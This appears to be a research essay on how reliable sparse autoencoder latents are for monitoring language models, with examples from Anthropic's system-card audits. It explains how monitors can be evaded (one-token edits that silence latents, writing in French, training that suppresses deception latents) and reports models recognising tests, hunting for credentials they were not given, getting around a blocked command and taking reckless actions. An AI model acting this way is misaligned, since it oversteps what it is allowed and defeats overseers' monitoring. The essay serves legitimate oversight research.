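Suppose a latent is active on 90% of the inputs that contain its concept and on 1% of those that don't. If the latent is active, the odds that the concept is present rise by a factor of 0.90/0.01, or 90. If it is inactive, they fall by a factor of 0.99/0.10, or about 10.

Now suppose an attacker silences nine in ten of the latent's correct activations. It is then active on only 9% of the inputs that contain the concept, and silence multiplies the odds by 0.91/0.99, or 0.92. If one input in 100 contains the concept, the chance that it is present is as follows:

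| | Latent active | Latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inputs | 48% | 0.1% |
| Attacked inputs | 8% | 0.9% |

Someone who didn't look at the latent would put the chance at 1%, so an inactive latent provides almost no information on attacked inputs.

Under this attack, an active latent still makes the odds that the concept is present nine times higher, because an attacker who wants to hide a concept has no reason to cause false alarms. If an attacker instead wanted to flood a monitor with false alarms, and could activate the latent on 60% of inputs without the concept, an active latent would raise the odds by a factor of only 1.5. But people who send harmful requests mostly want to avoid setting off the monitor, so an alarm should be more trustworthy than the absence of one.

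The average effect also depends on how common attacks are. If attackers produce 5% of the inputs that contain the concept, a latent that doesn't fire multiplies the odds that the concept is present by about 0.14 overall, which is nearly as informative as without attacks. That is acceptable for a researcher who studies ordinary text, but it may not be for a company that monitors for dangerous requests, because the attacked 5% could be the requests it most wants to catch.

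Checking more latents may add little evidence under attack, because one edit can suppress many of them at once. If two latents each miss the concept 10% of the time, independently, then finding both inactive divides the odds that the concept is present by about 100. If one edit could have suppressed both, finding the second inactive may add almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

### Silent latents when nobody is attacking

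A latent can miss its concept on ordinary text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, looked for a latent in Gemma 2 9B that could detect the phrase "living room". The best one had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences. When they translated the test sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 (0.5 is chance), and it wasn't active on the French phrase.

This latent may correctly represent the English phrase, while its description, "mentions of living rooms", is too broad. Either way, someone relying on the description would wrongly conclude that a French text doesn't mention a living room.

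Active latents can also have wrong labels. In the same study, one latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Its activity was good evidence of a place in Italy, but not of what the label described.

Other concepts may be hard for any single latent to detect because of the SAE's design. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE has built-in assumptions about how a model arranges its concepts. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else.

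Suppose a model represents two concepts with different strengths along one direction, where 0 means neither concept, 1 means concept A and 3 means concept B. A latent with a threshold of 0.5 is active for both concepts, and one with a threshold of 2 is active only for B, so no single threshold picks out A alone. A person could still detect A by checking that the first latent is active and the second is inactive, but this check relies on a latent being inactive, which an attacker may be able to arrange.

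TopK keeps only the most active latents for each input, so whether one latent fires depends on the others. This lets TopK latents handle some concepts that a flat boundary can't separate. But TopK activates the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all take up the same number of dimensions, and real concepts may not. Hindupur and colleagues point to evidence that truth lies along a single direction while the days of the week occupy a plane. In their experiments, which ranged from toy data to real activations, SAEs missed concepts that didn't fit the assumptions built into them, and switching to another type of SAE could reveal some concepts and hide others.

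*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts SAEs, which treat concepts as directions, with methods that treat concepts as points and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of a few of those points. Whether concepts are treated as directions or points affects which shapes a dictionary can recover.

A dictionary may also lack a latent for a concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a test on artificial data with known features, in which SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. SAEs may do better or worse on real models, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a dictionary covers most of what a model represents.

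### Are latents better than a simple probe?

If latents captured the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them might work better on unfamiliar inputs than a probe trained on the whole activation, because it would be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B.

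To make the task difficult, they paired some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. They also included harmful text in some harmless requests, for example by asking the model only to repeat it in capital letters. The test on unfamiliar inputs used new datasets, jailbreaks and harmless transformations.

The dense probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar inputs. No single latent could fit even the training data. Classifiers using about 20 latents could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probe on unfamiliar inputs. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

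Smith and colleagues also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions, and it did significantly worse on unfamiliar inputs than the probe trained on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE discards some of the relevant information, in which case choosing better latents from the same dictionary wouldn't fully solve the problem.

Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks to test whether adding SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has five ordinary methods. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, then uses it on the test data. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe on 14 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also gave no average benefit when data was scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled.

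A weak baseline can exaggerate the advantage of SAE probes. In one study, SAE probes that used latents from every token beat baselines that used only the last token on 19.6% of tasks. When the baselines could also use every token, the figure fell to 8.7%.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to reading such results as a failure of SAEs in particular. He argued that even a perfect decomposition into concepts might not make sparse classifiers generalize much better than dense ones. Neel Nanda, who worked on both studies, replied that he would have accepted slightly worse performance, but that a large gap suggested the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts. He added that the probing result was only one of several reasons for his pessimism.

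Marks rightly points out that the comparison tests for "harmful request", a category that people defined and that a model may represent through many smaller concepts. A probe trained on labeled examples can combine all of these concepts, so its success doesn't mean that an active latent is uninformative. But the probe is still the better choice for someone who needs to detect harmful requests and has labeled examples.

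Latents have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for punctuation could partly distinguish AI-written texts from human ones in a dataset. They examined the last characters of the texts and found that the AI-written ones ended in a period more often. Because they checked this directly, the finding doesn't depend on whether the latent was reliable. They later found the same pattern with an ordinary probe, though, so an SAE wasn't strictly necessary.

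### The case against latents in adversarial settings

Li and colleagues conclude that, without further processing, SAE latents might be unsuitable for monitoring and overseeing models. They add that their results shouldn't be read as a verdict against SAEs. They take their distinction between cooperative and adversarial settings from Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), whose *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* makes a more general argument about explanations.

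Suppose a bank has to explain why it rejected a loan application. The applicant might use the explanation to contest the decision, so the bank has a reason to give one that is hard to challenge. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank has many explanations to choose from, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. On a standard credit dataset, they found, for each person, more than 100 different explanations of the form "you would have received the loan if these details had been different". In another test, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their explanations could differ even when their predictions matched.

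The bank can therefore get a result that suits it without falsifying anything, by changing the explanation method, its settings, the model and the reference data until it does. Every choice can look reasonable.

Bordt and colleagues studied explanations of single decisions based on tables of personal data, not SAEs. But a company that shows an auditor its model's latents has similar freedom. It can choose the layer, the dictionary's type and size, the training data and the labels. Work by Hindupur and colleagues suggests that some of these choices affect which concepts appear. A company could train ten dictionaries and present the one that looks most reassuring. An auditor could prevent this by training a dictionary independently, or by fixing the settings before anyone sees the results, but neither would help if the company had altered the model itself.

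One defense of latents as evidence is that many attackers can't see the model's weights. The one-token search needs gradients from both the model and the SAE, and its results transferred only partly between models. This is a real obstacle for someone who uses a model over the internet, but not for the company being audited or anyone who attacks an open-weight model. Some ways to keep a latent from activating also require no search. For example, a user could avoid the "living room" latent by writing in French.

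Dense probes are probably open to attack as well, but that is a reason to be cautious about them too and doesn't make latents more reliable. The experiment by Smith and colleagues gives some evidence that dense probes are more robust, since the dense probe performed better on new jailbreaks. However, those jailbreaks were meant to get past the model's refusals, not a detector. A fair comparison would attack probes and latents directly, with equal effort.

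The best reply is that in much research, nobody is trying to manipulate the latents. A scientist who wants to learn how a model handles grammar can choose the sentences, test the latents on new ones and discard those that fail. Worst-case attacks matter little there, and Bordt and colleagues also accept that explanations can be useful for research and debugging. Ordinary failures, such as the French sentences, should worry this scientist more.

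Latents can become unreliable even without a human adversary. If a developer trained a model to keep its "deception" latents inactive, training would favor any change to the weights that deactivated them, whether or not the model became more honest. Inactive latents would then be poor evidence of honesty. Anthropic avoided the most direct form of this problem with Claude Mythos Preview by never using the latents as a training signal, though it sometimes fixed training problems that its latent monitor revealed.

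Finally, researchers can test whether the model uses a concept by steering it with the latent's decoder direction and observing how its behavior changes. But steering bypasses the encoder, so a latent could pass this test and still stop activating after a one-token edit. The test therefore adds little support for conclusions based on a latent's failure to activate.

### Latents in Anthropic's audits

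Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, show how a developer has combined latents with other evidence. In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in Anthropic's safety tests, but it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so it might have behaved worse if it had believed the situation was real.

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers chose ten latents that might be involved in recognizing tests, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of them had become more active on safety tests during training. The researchers also built four directions without the SAE, by subtracting the activations on pairs of prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. They steered the model away from each of the 14 directions.

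The experiment used 100 scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. The unmodified model mentioned that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Steering away from any of the 14 directions reduced these mentions, and steering away from some of them also made the model misbehave, at most 8 or 9% of the time.

Strong steering in any direction might have the same effect, so the researchers repeated the experiment with ten random latents, scaled to the same length. Steering with these reduced the mentions less and caused no misbehavior. This is fairly good evidence that some of the chosen directions matter for the model's behavior, although the researchers adjusted the steering strength by hand to get visible effects.

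The other checks gave weaker results:

- On a second set of scenarios, about sabotaging research, steering led to misbehavior in only one or a few of 50 trials.
- On a third set, about financial crimes, it led to none.
- In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, without steering, the four latents only weakly predicted misbehavior among responses that didn't mention a test.

The last result matters most for anyone who wants to read latents without changing them, because a direction can affect behavior when researchers manipulate it and still explain little of the natural variation in the model's behavior. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that the directions mix test recognition with something related to ethics, in which case the misbehavior could come from changing the ethics-related part.

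The steering didn't require the SAE, since directions from simple pairs of prompts also worked. Nanda cites this case as an example of simple steering doing better than more complex methods in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), a talk about his team's move toward methods it can test on practical tasks.

Anthropic used latents on a much larger scale to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The monitor used a 99th-percentile cutoff, so each latent should flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts. With 100 independent latents, for example, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would get at least one flag, so a flag alone is weak evidence. Anthropic used another model to group the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the latent was active for an uninteresting reason, such as when the model was only reading about deception or writing a deceptive character in a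 story. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

Steering experiments on the same model showed that knowing a latent is active isn't enough to tell which way it pushes behavior. In one transcript, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given, while a latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the latent reduced the searching because the model tried ordinary means instead. Strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. Anthropic suggests that the latent represents both the risky action and the idea that the action is bad.

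Anthropic also compared latents with the output of an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe an activation in words. The results agreed on many transcripts. In the blocked-command case, latents for secrecy and evasion were active, but the verbalizer's descriptions indicated that the model regarded its workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents showed the model was getting around a check, but not that it thought this was wrong. That conclusion is uncertain because the verbalizer can invent details.

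In at least one case, Anthropic treated the absence of active latents as evidence about a model's intent. Mythos Preview had been told not to look at certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. No worrying latents were active as it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that this was an accident. That conclusion is more reasonable than it would usually be, because nobody was trying to suppress the latents, and those for cheating and privileged information evidently worked in this setting, since they became strongly active once the answer appeared. But they could still have missed an intention that the model represented differently.

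To measure how often Mythos Preview recognized a test without mentioning it, Anthropic relied mainly on the verbalizer and a probe instead of SAE latents. It found signs of recognition, mentioned or not, in 7.6% of the model's turns in automated behavior tests. To check for false alarms, it ran the verbalizer on about 2,700 turns from real coding sessions and found such signs in seven. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a similar difference using a newer tool that also turns activations into text. The tool indicated that Claude recognized a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

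These comparisons with real use give an estimate of how often a tool raises a false alarm, but they don't show how often it misses a case, because nobody knows how many tests the model recognized.

Outside readers can't repeat any of this, because neither Claude's weights nor its dictionaries are public. Like the loan applicant, they depend on a company with an interest in the result to choose the latents and the transcripts. Findings unfavorable to the company are therefore easier to believe. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, and that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that these actions cross a line. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate this. A report that no worrying latents were active would need more support, such as a measured miss rate on cases where the developer already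 knew the answer.
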